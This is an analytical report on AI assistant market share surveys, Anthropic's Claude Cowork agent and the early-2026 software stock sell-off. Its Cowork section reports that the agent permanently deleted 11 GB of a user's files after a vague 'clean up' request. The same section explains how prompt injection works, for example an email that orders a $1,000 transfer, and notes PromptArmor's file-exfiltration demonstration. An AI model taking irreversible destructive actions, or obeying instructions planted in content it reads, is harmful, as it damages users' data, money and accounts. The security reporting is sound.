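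Other surveys leave little doubt that ChatGPT leads and Gemini is second. S&P Global (2025) found in a late 2025 survey that 73% of US adults who used generative AI had used ChatGPT, four in ten had used Gemini and 26% had used Copilot or its predecessor, Bing AI. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Copilot, Claude and other assistants shared the remaining 17%.

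People who did use Copilot seem to have liked it well enough. The American Customer Satisfaction Index surveyed 2,711 people in March 2026 and scored Gemini at 76 out of 100, Copilot at 74, and ChatGPT and Claude at 73 (McIntyre, 2026, *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey*). Copilot's score may be inflated because people who had given up on it probably didn't rate it, but it would be unlikely to come second if most of its users disliked it.

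### Known to many, used by fewer

Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) reports that 57% of US AI users surveyed in May 2026 had heard of Copilot and 21% actively used it. About 36% of those who had heard of Copilot used it monthly, the lowest rate among the major brands. The rate was about 57% for both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Copilot's overall use had hardly changed since the previous survey in January, but its user base had shifted toward people with less education and lower incomes. Use fell from 37% to 22% among postgraduates and from 33% to 29% among people earning over $100,000. It rose by 5 points among people without a college degree and by 3 points among those earning under $50,000. Claude gained 8 points among postgraduates and 9 among high earners, the groups that Morning Consult considers most likely to pay for a subscription.

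Morning Consult does not state its sample size, which matters most for the 15-point fall among postgraduates. If each survey included 150 postgraduates, for instance, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points. The survey also does not follow individuals, so the postgraduates who stopped using Copilot may not be the ones who took up Claude.

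Surveys differ even on whether awareness of Copilot has risen or fallen. Morning Consult found that it rose by 4 points. Recon, which surveyed people who use AI at least weekly, found that it fell from 58% to 49% in the year to June 2026.

### Whether office habits follow people home

Microsoft could hope that employees who get Copilot at work will start using it at home. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* tests this with an April 2026 survey of 2,663 US consumers. Among people whose employer supplied an AI tool, 78% also used it for personal tasks.

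To estimate how much of this comes from work, PYMNTS compared people who use an assistant at work with people who use it only privately, and called the difference "crossover lift". Copilot had the highest lift, at 10 points, followed by Gemini, Claude and Perplexity at 9 and ChatGPT at 4. A one-point lead is too small to mean much in a survey of this size. People who use an assistant at work may also differ from private users in other ways, such as being keener on AI in general.

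Copilot's presence in the office gave it a measurable advantage, but from a low base. Among people who use AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 47% Copilot. PYMNTS also found that 66% of these workers used ChatGPT both at work and at home, compared with 30% for Copilot. That works out to about 90% of ChatGPT's work users and 64% of Copilot's.

Copilot's crossover rate from work to home was highest among baby boomers and older people, at 79%, and lowest among Mac users and people who considered AI unnecessary for their jobs, at under 50%. PYMNTS interprets this as a sign that people used Copilot at home because it was already on their computers. The Mac figure fits that explanation well, but the age figure is less clear evidence for it, since older people may just prefer to stay with one tool.

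### Google's own comparison

Google (2026) published a comparison more flattering to Gemini in January. It had commissioned the research firm Hypothesis Group to survey 1,602 full-time employees in the US, the UK, Germany, France, India, Japan and Brazil. About half used Workspace and half used Microsoft 365, and the two groups were similar in country, industry and company size. The survey was blinded.

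| What respondents reported | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The office suite's AI features provide value, not just hype | 82% | 66% |
| Use of the assistant several times a day | 57% | 48% |
| Very confident of fitting the assistant into their work | 55% | 39% |
| High or very high return on investment | 54% | 39% |

Google presents the second row as how often Gemini and Copilot users use their assistant. But the question in the appendix questionnaire is how often "employees at your company" use it, so the 57% and 48% are respondents' impressions of their colleagues' use.

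Decision-makers made up 86% of the Workspace group and 80% of the Microsoft group, and more than four in ten respondents worked in IT or security. People who choose software or have to defend the choice may judge its return on investment differently from the staff who use it. Only about 110 Workspace users and 160 Microsoft 365 users were ordinary employees. Among them, too, reported use was more frequent for Gemini than for Copilot, by 46% to 34%.

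A 15-point difference in perceived return is still unlikely to be chance in a sample of this size. Price may explain part of it, because buyers need less benefit to justify a tool included in the subscription than one that costs an extra $30 a month. Hypothesis Group ran the survey in June and July 2025, before Gemini 3 was released, so that model could not have affected the result.

### Whether Gemini took Copilot's users

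Gemini appears to have taken share much more from ChatGPT than from Copilot. In Apptopia's US figures, ChatGPT's share fell 15 points between August 2025 and February 2026 and Gemini's rose 12, while Copilot's stayed at around 10%. In Similarweb's figures for the year to January 2026, ChatGPT's share fell 22.2 points, Gemini's rose 15.8 and Copilot's fell 0.4. Copilot had too few web visits for its losses to explain Gemini's growth.

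Copilot's website traffic fell by 19% over the 12 weeks to 2 January 2026, which included the Christmas holidays. ChatGPT's fell by 22% and Perplexity's by 27%, while Gemini's rose by 49%. Windows Latest treats Copilot's fall as a problem specific to that product, although its own table includes the larger falls for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Recon's survey of paying users is the only large set of figures in which Copilot lost heavily while Gemini gained. Copilot lost 7.3 points and Gemini gained 2.9. If both are shares of the same group and Gemini's entire gain came from Copilot, Gemini would account for about 40% of Copilot's loss, and the other 60% would have gone elsewhere.

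Shares give only indirect evidence of which assistants people switched between. In the summer of 2026, some months after the reorganization, Recon asked people directly about switching. Of 31,569 US adults who use AI at least a few times a month, 18% had changed their main assistant in the previous three months, and 5,751 named both the old one and the new one.

| Assistant | People who switched to it | People who left it | Net change |
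|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,325 | 1,871 | +454 |
| Claude | 633 | 376 | +257 |
| Gemini | 1,400 | 1,251 | +149 |
| Copilot | 388 | 496 | −108 |

Recon does not publish how many people switched from Copilot to Gemini. At most 496 of the 1,400 people who moved to Gemini (35%) came from Copilot, and the true number was surely lower because ChatGPT attracted more switchers than any other assistant.

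About 90% of the switchers who answered a follow-up question still used their old assistant as a second or third tool. Recon found that 52% of AI users regularly used a second assistant. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, found that 37.8% of 17,130 US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans also paid for a rival in the first half of 2026. Claude was the most common rival, at 24.5%.

PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* concludes instead that most consumers start with one chatbot and try no others. The findings differ partly because Recon's sample excludes people who use AI less than a few times a month, who are the least likely to have tried several assistants.

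Of the people who switched to Copilot and had a paid version, 65% had an employer or team covering the cost. If one of these employees starts to prefer Gemini, the company keeps paying for the Copilot licence at least until someone reviews the contract. Many office workers could therefore have become regular Gemini users by March 2026 with little effect yet on Microsoft's revenue from paid seats. The surveys are consistent with that, but none of them tracked whether employers later cancelled Copilot licences.

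### Why Google's reach worked better

Wide distribution usually doesn't make an assistant people's favourite. In Recon's switching data, the three largest net losers were Amazon's Alexa+, Meta AI and Copilot, all of which come with products people already have. Gemini was the only assistant distributed this way to make a net gain. IEEE ComSoc attributes Gemini's growth to its place in Chrome, Android and Google's cloud services, but Microsoft also had wide distribution through Windows and Office.

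The timing suggests that Gemini gained users because the product improved. Gemini was already on Android phones in January 2025, when it had 14.7% of app users, according to Nolan's Apptopia figures. These appear to be US figures, because they match Apptopia's later US series. Its share slipped to about 13% by August, then reached 25.2% by January 2026. Gemini was on Android phones throughout this period, but its share rose only in the months when Google released Nano Banana and Gemini 3.

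People who switched to Gemini gave mixed reasons. Only 119 wrote one in their own words, and about a quarter of those mentioned Google Search, Chrome, Android or their phone. One wrote that it "just starts when I type on Google search". In Recon's ranked list of reasons, Gemini's new users ranked better answers as their top reason about as often as ChatGPT's new users did. Google's reach probably got people to try Gemini, and the answers were good enough for some of them to stay.

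Microsoft's placement was also less useful for this purpose. People might want a chatbot when they go to a search box or a phone with a question, but they open Excel to work on a spreadsheet. In Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Copilot Lapped by 900 Million ChatGPT Downloads* (2025), a data manager who preferred ChatGPT and Grok says he usually opened Copilot by hitting its keyboard key by mistake. By November 2025 Microsoft was paying popular influencers to promote Copilot to young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Influencers Try to Make Copilot as Cool as ChatGPT* (2025).

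Google also had its own model to launch, whereas Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models. When those improved, people could get the benefit by opening ChatGPT. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft could offer a close connection to a person's documents and mail, but Google was catching up. *Microsoft’s Nadella Pressures Deputies to Accelerate Copilot Improvements*, by Holmes, Woo and Efrati, describes an email that Nadella sent in late 2025 to the engineers building consumer Copilot. On the same thread, a Microsoft manager noted that Gemini had recently become better at working with files in Google Drive.

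## Anthropic's Claude Cowork and how it works

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 as an agent for people who do not program. The user opens a folder and describes the result they want, and Cowork works through the steps and saves its output as files. Google's Gemini competed with Copilot mainly as a chatbot, whereas Anthropic offered Cowork as a way to hand over whole office tasks.

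### From Claude Code to Cowork

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code takes instructions in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, and carries them out by writing and running code. Code can also rename files or add up expenses, and users soon gave Claude Code jobs unrelated to software. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, mentioned people using it to build slide decks, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive and control an oven.

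Some of these users worked for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's major engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code and that even non-developers were reportedly encouraged to use it.

In Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, Cowork engineer Felix Rieseberg recalls that Anthropic saw this kind of use grow in December 2025. His team then built Cowork in about a week and a half. Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) reports that Cherny said Claude Code wrote "all" of it, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reports that he said "pretty much" all of it.

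The team could build Cowork in a week and a half because most of the parts already existed. According to Rieseberg, Anthropic had been making prototypes of such a product for at least a year and a half, and the team combined the best pieces from them with Claude Code as the core. A competitor without those parts could not expect to build a similar product as quickly.

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that Cowork was ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and some protections already set up. Rieseberg describes it in much the same way and says most of the other differences are in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request.

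### A task from start to finish

Willison tried Cowork on launch day with a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked it to look at the drafts he had started in the last three months, check that he had not already published them on his website, and suggest the ones closest to being ready.

Cowork made the connected folder available inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on the real one. Commands that Cowork ran there could reach that folder but not the rest of the user's files. Anthropic later said that only commands and code ran inside the virtual machine. The Claude app read files and fetched web pages directly on the user's computer, within limits set by a permission system.

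Cowork's first command searched the folder for text, Markdown and web-page files modified in the past 90 days and found 46. Willison had asked for drafts he had *started* in that time, so the search would also have included older drafts he had recently edited. The difference may not have mattered here, but he could see it only because he can read the command.

Cowork then set about reading the drafts to find out what each was about, and ran 44 searches of Willison's website to see which he had published. A sidebar showed the steps it had completed and the files it was using. At the end it recommended three drafts, in this order:

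1. A long piece answering common arguments about language models, which it said needed only a final review.
2. A shorter piece about viewing the logs of programming agents.
3. An upgrade guide for people who write plug-ins for Willison's software.

Willison called this a good response, but the third choice was wrong. He had never meant the upgrade guide for his blog, and its instructions were already public in the software's documentation, but Cowork had searched only the website he named. He caught the mistake immediately because he had written the drafts. Someone who had taken over the folder from a colleague might have published the guide again.

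He then asked for something to encourage him to finish. Cowork wrote a web page with confetti, dancing emojis and a progress bar showing the top draft as 95% ready.

None of this required Cowork to change or delete Willison's files. For riskier steps, Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that Claude would ask before taking "any significant actions", but did not say which actions were significant. Rieseberg argues that asking about every step would not work, because a lawyer or a marketer cannot judge whether an agent should install a particular programming tool. Inside the virtual machine, Claude can install what it needs without asking.

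Cowork can divide larger jobs among sub-agents, separate copies of Claude that each handle one part. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*, a tutorial from January 2026, gives the example of a user choosing between four suppliers. The user has a separate sub-agent research each one. Every sub-agent starts without the others' material, so the fourth supplier gets as much attention as the first. The main agent then combines the findings into a comparison.

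Users can add instructions while Cowork is working. Some tasks ran for an hour or longer in tests for *Vibe Check* (2026), a review by Every, which sells subscriptions to AI tools and to writing about them. Connectors let Cowork use services such as Asana and Notion, and a browser extension lets it click through websites and fill in forms.

### What Copilot could already do

The press immediately compared Cowork with Copilot. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, wrote that Anthropic was now competing more directly with Microsoft for business customers. The publication Every claimed that no direct competitor offered non-developers an agent with a graphical interface and access to their computer.

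Microsoft 365 Copilot already had two agent features, Researcher and Agent Mode, when Anthropic released Cowork. In October 2025 Microsoft had also announced Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that would work on local files, for people who test unfinished versions of Windows. Anthropic was earlier, however, in selling ordinary subscribers an agent that could work in their folders.

Agent Mode worked inside Office programs, on the kinds of document those programs handle, while Cowork started from a folder that could hold any mixture of files. Cowork could also write a small program when it had no ready-made tool for the job. Willison's task involved a folder of Markdown and web files and a public website, but no Office documents. One of Anthropic's own examples, turning receipt screenshots into an expenses spreadsheet, also starts outside Excel.

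Copilot could search an employee's mail, meetings and company files from the start because Microsoft already stored them, while Cowork needed a connector for each service. Microsoft's Purview also kept compliance records of Copilot's activity. Cowork's sessions stayed on the user's computer, a drawback for any employer that had to keep such records.

Customers could use Cowork with Microsoft's programs. In one example from Anthropic's tutorial, Claude collects customer complaints from Teams, then searches SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing company documents, for material to use in the replies. Because a company could keep its Microsoft 365 subscription and give this work to Claude, Cowork was a more direct threat to Copilot, which cost an extra $30 a month, than to the subscription itself.

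### Releases and plug-ins

Anthropic opened Cowork to more customers in quick steps.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Cowork for Max subscribers ($100 or $200 a month), on Macs only |
| 16 January | Access for Pro subscribers ($20 a month) |
| 23 January | Access for Team and Enterprise plans |
| 30 January | Plug-ins, for all paid plans |
| 10 February | A Windows version with the same features as the Mac version |

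Within four days of launch, Cowork's lowest price dropped from $100 to $20 a month, below Copilot's list price for businesses. The two prices are only loosely comparable, because the $20 plan, Pro, is for individuals and limits use.

The Windows release mattered most for competition with Microsoft, since Copilot's customers are largely companies whose staff work on Windows PCs. Cowork did not run on Windows for its first four weeks. Anthropic still labelled it a research preview in February, and it had been on Windows for five weeks when Microsoft reorganized its Copilot teams on 17 March.

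A plug-in specializes Cowork for one kind of work. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, it can bundle skills (written instructions for a task), connectors to the services where the data is, short typed commands that start common jobs, and sub-agents. A sales plug-in, for example, could connect Claude to the customer database, teach it the company's sales process and add a command for researching a possible buyer.

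Anthropic released 11 plug-ins that its own staff had built and used. Seven were for specific fields: sales, finance, law, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The other four were for analyzing data, searching company documents, managing daily tasks and making new plug-ins. Each is a set of files that customers can open and edit, and Anthropic published them all as open source. At first, Cowork saved plug-ins only on each user's machine, but Anthropic promised that better tools for sharing them across a company would come in the following weeks.

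The legal plug-in attracted the most attention because investors sold shares in legal-data and software companies in the days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Legal*, the plug-in compares a contract clause by clause with a company's playbook, its written list of acceptable terms. It marks each clause green, yellow or red and suggests new wording. It also sorts incoming confidentiality agreements into those ready for standard approval, those a lawyer should look at and those that need a full review.

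If a company's playbook accepts payment deadlines of 30 to 45 days and a supplier's contract demands payment within 15, the plug-in should flag the clause and propose 30 days instead. It can do this only if someone at the company has first written down the acceptable deadlines. Anthropic advises that licensed attorneys review everything the plug-in produces. The plug-in could save lawyers time on routine contracts, but it does not replace their judgement about unusual ones.

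### What "viral" rested on

Axios called Cowork "viral" on 13 January, one day after the launch. At the time, only Mac users with a subscription costing at least $100 a month could use it. The article cites "early buzz" and comments from enthusiasts but gives no user or download numbers.

Cowork got a lot of press attention. Fortune called it a possible threat to dozens of startups in its headline, VentureBeat called it a direct challenge to Copilot, and TechRadar suggested it might advance AI in many ways if widely adopted. Most of this coverage appeared within days of the launch, so it reflects what journalists expected from the product more than how offices were using it.

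Anthropic gave no user count for Cowork in its launch announcement, in the updates it added up to 10 February or in its plug-in announcement. Several other figures can look like substitutes:

- The $1 billion in revenue mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) belongs to Claude Code.
- Claude's 9 million daily app users in March include people who only chat with it, and its rise to first place in Apple's app store in February came from the phone app, which could not run Cowork at the time.
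- The delivery company DoorDash gave all 4,000 of its employees access to Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*. Access, like a paid Copilot seat, is not evidence of use.
- Users of Claude's Enterprise plan who do not write code averaged under $75 a month, as Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. This average is not specific to Cowork, and it dates from long after the launch.

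Nobody outside Anthropic could calculate how many people used Cowork before Microsoft's reorganization, or how many of them also had Copilot. Cowork may have worried Microsoft's managers long before it took many customers from Microsoft, by showing what an agent could do.

### Rough edges and lost files

The first reviewers liked the idea better than the product. Dan Shipper and Kieran Klaassen, who tested it for Every, rated the concept green and the execution yellow, and Klaassen called the interface "janky". Every found Cowork less capable than Claude Code and reported that it could not finish one of five test tasks. Willison could not work out how to close a sidebar that squeezed the page he had asked for into a narrow column.

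Shipper told Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time. He thought the harder problem was learning to hand over a job and come back an hour later, because people without a technical background are used to waiting for each answer. Shipper runs Every, which had access a few hours before the public, so its verdict and his remarks to Axios are not independent.

In its January tutorial, Anthropic listed Cowork's limitations. Sessions did not carry over to the web or to phones, and users could not share them with colleagues. Cowork had no memory of earlier chats, and users could not switch between Cowork and ordinary chat partway through a conversation.

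According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic responded to doubts about quality by arguing that Cowork would avoid "workslop", AI output that takes more time to fix than it saves, because software engineers already relied on the same architecture in Claude Code. The argument is weaker for office work than for programming, because a draft report can't be tested by running it, as code can, and a mistake like the one about Willison's upgrade guide produces no error message.

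File deletion was a more serious risk. DZone, a website for programmers, describes a user who recorded his first session on launch day and asked Cowork to "clean up" a folder. Cowork permanently deleted 11 GB of files without moving them to the trash. The virtual machine did not prevent this because it protects only files outside the connected folder.

Anthropic had warned in the launch announcement that Claude could delete local files "if it's instructed to" and might misinterpret instructions, so users should make them very clear. But people normally give instructions as vague as "clean up this folder," and Anthropic had suggested using Cowork to tidy a downloads folder. Anthropic later added a prompt that requires the user's permission before Cowork permanently deletes anything. As of November 2026, the prompt still did not cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types directly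 on the user's screen.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can also turn Cowork against its user. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a file or web page as text, so it can mistake a sentence in the file or page for an instruction. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of her emails, one of which contains an order to transfer $1,000. If the attack succeeds, Claude follows the order.

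Anthropic explains that such an attack requires Claude to be able both to read material from outside the sources the user trusts and to take actions that could harm the user. Removing either ability makes an attack much harder, but it also makes the agent much less useful. An assistant would be only a chatbot if it could not act, and it could not research suppliers on the web if it read only trusted files.

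At launch, Anthropic said that it had built "sophisticated defenses" but that agent safety was still an active area of development across the industry. On its help page, it advised users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from Cowork, limit it to trusted websites, and watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an attack. Eighteen days after launch, Anthropic released a finance plug-in, which is somewhat at odds with its advice about financial documents.

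Willison objected to the last piece of advice because he thought it unfair to expect ordinary users who don't program to recognise the signs of prompt injection. A suspicious command may be one sign of an attack, but Anthropic had designed Cowork so that people would not have to read commands. He did credit Anthropic with being honest about the danger, and he considered Cowork's default protections better than his own habit of running Claude Code with the permission checks turned off.

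Within days of the launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to make Cowork leak a user's files, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it would update the virtual machine to restrict access to sensitive files. A researcher had reported a similar weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and Anthropic had not fixed it before releasing the same technology to a less technical audience.

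Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that Cowork's intended users, unlike technical users, usually do not know how to isolate an agent or avoid risky connectors. Gal Moyal of Noma Security added that connectors put more than local files at risk, because an agent that can use someone's accounts can also send emails or publish posts in that person's name.

Rieseberg had argued that Silicon Valley undervalued the local computer, but on 6 October 2026 Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, tasks now continue when the user closes the laptop, and the user can check on them from a phone. But any local file that Claude opens for such a task passes through Anthropic's servers.

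The move protects the user's computer from faulty or malicious code, but Claude can still read an email containing malicious instructions and follow them through a connected account. Anthropic therefore trains the model to refuse such instructions, scans incoming material and, in the automatic mode, checks most actions before they run. It says an attack could still succeed, and it holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including scheduled tasks that run unattended.

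## The fall in software shares in January and February 2026

Investors began selling software shares within days of Claude Cowork's launch on 12 January 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic knew how many offices used it. By 23 February, an index of large software companies had lost 25% of its value, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Microsoft's shares also fell, but their worst day was 29 January, before Cowork's plug-ins came out. Analysts blamed that day's fall mainly on Microsoft's spending, its cloud business and its dependence on OpenAI.

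### From the launch to the recovery

Software shares had been weakening for months before the February sell-off. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, had already lost about 40% of its value, according to The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026). Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that as recently as October, investors had priced shares as if almost every technology company would win, Fortune (2026) reported. If he was right, some of the later fall corrected prices that had been too high.

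By 18 January, SaaS shares were down 15% for the year, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had just finished its worst week since 2022. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) attributes the fall to Cowork, but the 15% is measured from the start of January, so some of the fall may predate Cowork's launch.

The sharper fall came after Anthropic released its plug-ins for legal, sales, finance and other office work on Friday 30 January. On Tuesday 3 February, a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares lost 6%, its worst day since April 2025. Traders attributed the fall to a release on Anthropic's website, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026).

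Investors had already had a weekend and a full trading day to react to the legal plug-in when shares fell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense*, points to another trigger, Monday evening's earnings call at the data-analysis company Palantir. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many SaaS companies risked becoming irrelevant. The call fits the timing better, but it does not explain the heavy losses at legal companies, which point to the plug-in. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 16% in their worst day on record, and LegalZoom fell nearly 20%.

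The selling continued for two more days. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell 0.73% on Wednesday. The index fell another 4.6% on Thursday, its seventh losing session in a row, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 that Thursday, a new model it promoted for financial research. FactSet, which sells financial data, dropped 10%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*.

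The index reached a ten-month low on 23 February, after Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which AI displaces so much software and so many workers that unemployment reaches 10.2%. On the same day, IBM's shares had their biggest daily fall in more than 25 years, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could modernize code written in an old programming language used on IBM's machines.

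The next day Anthropic announced it was developing plug-ins with some of the companies investors had been worried about, including FactSet, DocuSign and Salesforce's Slack. The index rose 1.4% and IGV, a widely followed fund of software shares, rose 2.4%, according to Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal (2026) of Reuters. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Optimistic That Worst Of Software Wipeout Is Over* reported in March that IGV had gained 13% since 23 February. But it had lost 35% between its September high and that date, so it was still about 27% below the high. IGV then fell again, and on 9 April it closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

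### What the published totals cover

News estimates of the losses range from $285 billion to $2 trillion, mostly because they cover different shares and periods. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, wrote that software companies had lost $2 trillion in one week. Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) gives the same total for the whole period since October, with half of it in the latest two weeks. Reuters' timeline agrees with the other counts, so the one-week claim is probably a mistake.

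| Loss | Shares covered | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Bloomberg |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 4 February | *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* |
| About $1 trillion | Same index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| About $2 trillion | Same index | October 2025 to mid-February | *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* |
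| 25% | S&P Software & Services Index | 12 January to 23 February | *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* |
| 35% | IGV fund | September 2025 high to 23 February | Bloomberg |

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* attributes the $285 billion loss to the software index alone, which is unlikely. Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported that the index had lost about 13% by 3 February. If the $830 billion loss was a little over 13% of the index's value, the index was worth about $6 trillion before the slide, and its 4% fall on 3 February amounted to a little over $200 billion. Bloomberg's wider list of industries fits the $285 billion better.

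The $1 trillion fall in software shares is a poor measure of the damage done by Anthropic's plug-ins. More than a third of it was the $357 billion in market value that Microsoft lost on 29 January, after an earnings report and the day before Anthropic released the plug-ins.

### The argument against per-user software

Lian Jye Su, a technology analyst quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026), explained that investors saw Cowork as a threat to companies such as Salesforce and Workday because their business relies on people continuing to use their programs. The argument has four steps:

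1. Agents can do work that runs across several programs.
2. A company with agents will need fewer people using each program, or fewer programs.
3. Software billed per user will then earn less.
4. Software vendors cannot make up the loss by charging for the agents' work.

Cowork could already work across programs, including Microsoft's. The best objection to the fear that AI will replace such programs is that Cowork still depends on them. Deutsche Bank's analysts wrote that "Claude is only as useful as the data it connects to" and that the records and workflows in existing systems are very hard to copy, according to Dow Jones' *AI Crushed Software Stocks. Now It's Saving Them*. Those systems also control which records each employee may see. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that an AI would use existing tools rather than reinvent them, according to Daily Sabah's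 *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*.

This is a good reason to think that software companies will survive, but a weaker reason to think they will keep their revenue. If an agent fetches customer records from Salesforce for ten salespeople, their employer still needs Salesforce but may not need ten seats. Agents could also make it easier for customers to switch programs. Many stay with a program because their staff know how to use it, which matters less if an agent uses it for them.

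A company could also use AI to write its own replacement for a program. Lee Robinson of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, wrote that his company had replaced Sanity, the paid system it used to manage its web pages, and was saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Sanity's spokesman replied that its product also helps people work together, which Cursor's version could not easily reproduce. Cursor is an unusual customer because it employs programmers who specialise in this kind of tool.

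Mark Murphy, who leads J.P. Morgan's research on US business software, called it an "illogical leap" to conclude from Cowork's plug-ins that every company would write and maintain its own critical systems. *Weekly Market Update* (2026), from the investment firm Goelzer, lists reliability, security and compliance among the reasons why large organisations switch slowly. Buyers also want a supplier they can hold accountable if, for example, a payroll program miscalculates employees' tax. A company that writes its own program can hold only its own staff responsible.

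The prediction that companies will need fewer users is easier to believe. MGI Research's *How to Pressure-Test the Seat-based SaaS Business Model* groups seats by the work they support. Seats for data-entry clerks and first-line support staff are the most exposed, because employers bought them only to process routine work. A finance chief who uses a planning program to make decisions will probably keep a seat. Seats used mainly for communicating or approving things are in between.

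MGI objects that better tools have often created more work for software. Spreadsheets automated calculation, and companies responded by doing far more analysis with more people. But this time agents could do much of the extra analysis, and MGI does not treat the offset as guaranteed. Goelzer also notes that seat growth had slowed alongside hiring, so a vendor can lose sales because its customers employ fewer people, even if agents have not replaced anyone.

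### What a loss of seats would cost

Suppose a customer pays a software company $50 a month for each of 1,000 seats, or $600,000 a year. If the customer gives up 100 seats, the company loses $60,000 a year. To recover that from the remaining 900 seats, it has to charge about $5.56 more a month for each, an increase of 11%.

The necessary increase grows faster than the loss of seats, because there are fewer seats left to share it.

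| Seats lost | Seats left | Monthly price needed to earn $600,000 a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | $55.56 | 11% |
| 20% | 800 | $62.50 | 25% |
| 30% | 700 | $71.43 | 43% |
| 40% | 600 | $83.33 | 67% |
| 50% | 500 | $100.00 | 100% |

The example assumes that the customer gives up no more seats at the higher price. If the customer cancels another 45 after the first increase, the vendor's revenue falls to $570,000. The example also treats flat revenue as success, although shareholders had paid for growth. To increase revenue by 10% after losing a tenth of its seats, the vendor would need to charge $61.11 a seat, an increase of 22%.

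An 11% price increase seems achievable, especially if the vendor adds AI features. If the customer cut 20% of its seats, the increase needed to recover the lost revenue would probably lead it to ask competitors for prices. If it cut 30% or more, full recovery through price alone at a single contract renewal seems implausible. MGI expects the most exposed vendors to lose 15–30% of their seats over three to five years. Recovering a 30% loss over five years would take price increases of about 7% a year, which is hard but not absurd for a program that customers can't easily replace.

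### Charging for the agents' work

The vendor could also charge for what agents do. MGI gives the example of a company that loses 40% of its seats, raises the price of the rest by 50% and adds AI fees worth 30% of its former seat revenue. The remaining seats would bring in 90% of the old revenue (60% × 1.5) and the fees would raise the total to 120%, which is better than MGI's description of roughly flat to slightly up. Getting customers to pay both the higher price and the new fees is the difficult part.

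*Per-Seat Software Pricing Isn't Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam*, from the consulting firm Bain, explains why customers might refuse to buy AI agents. For example, a vendor might offer a $40,000 agent that could eventually replace an $80,000 sales employee. The customer has to pay for both the agent and the employee until it knows whether the agent works, so its costs rise by 50% before it saves anything. The vendor also needs ways to measure what the agent achieved, and salespeople who know how to sell something other than per-seat licenses.

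Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, was far more optimistic. He told investors that agents could triple or quadruple what Salesforce earns from a customer, because customers would get at least that much more value from its products, according to Briefly's *Salesforce opts for seat-based AI licensing*. The same article cites a Gartner forecast that agents could account for about 30% of business application revenue by 2035, up from 2% in 2025. Salesforce sells agents, so Benioff had an interest in promoting them, and the forecast doesn't show that the revenue will go to today's vendors rather than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

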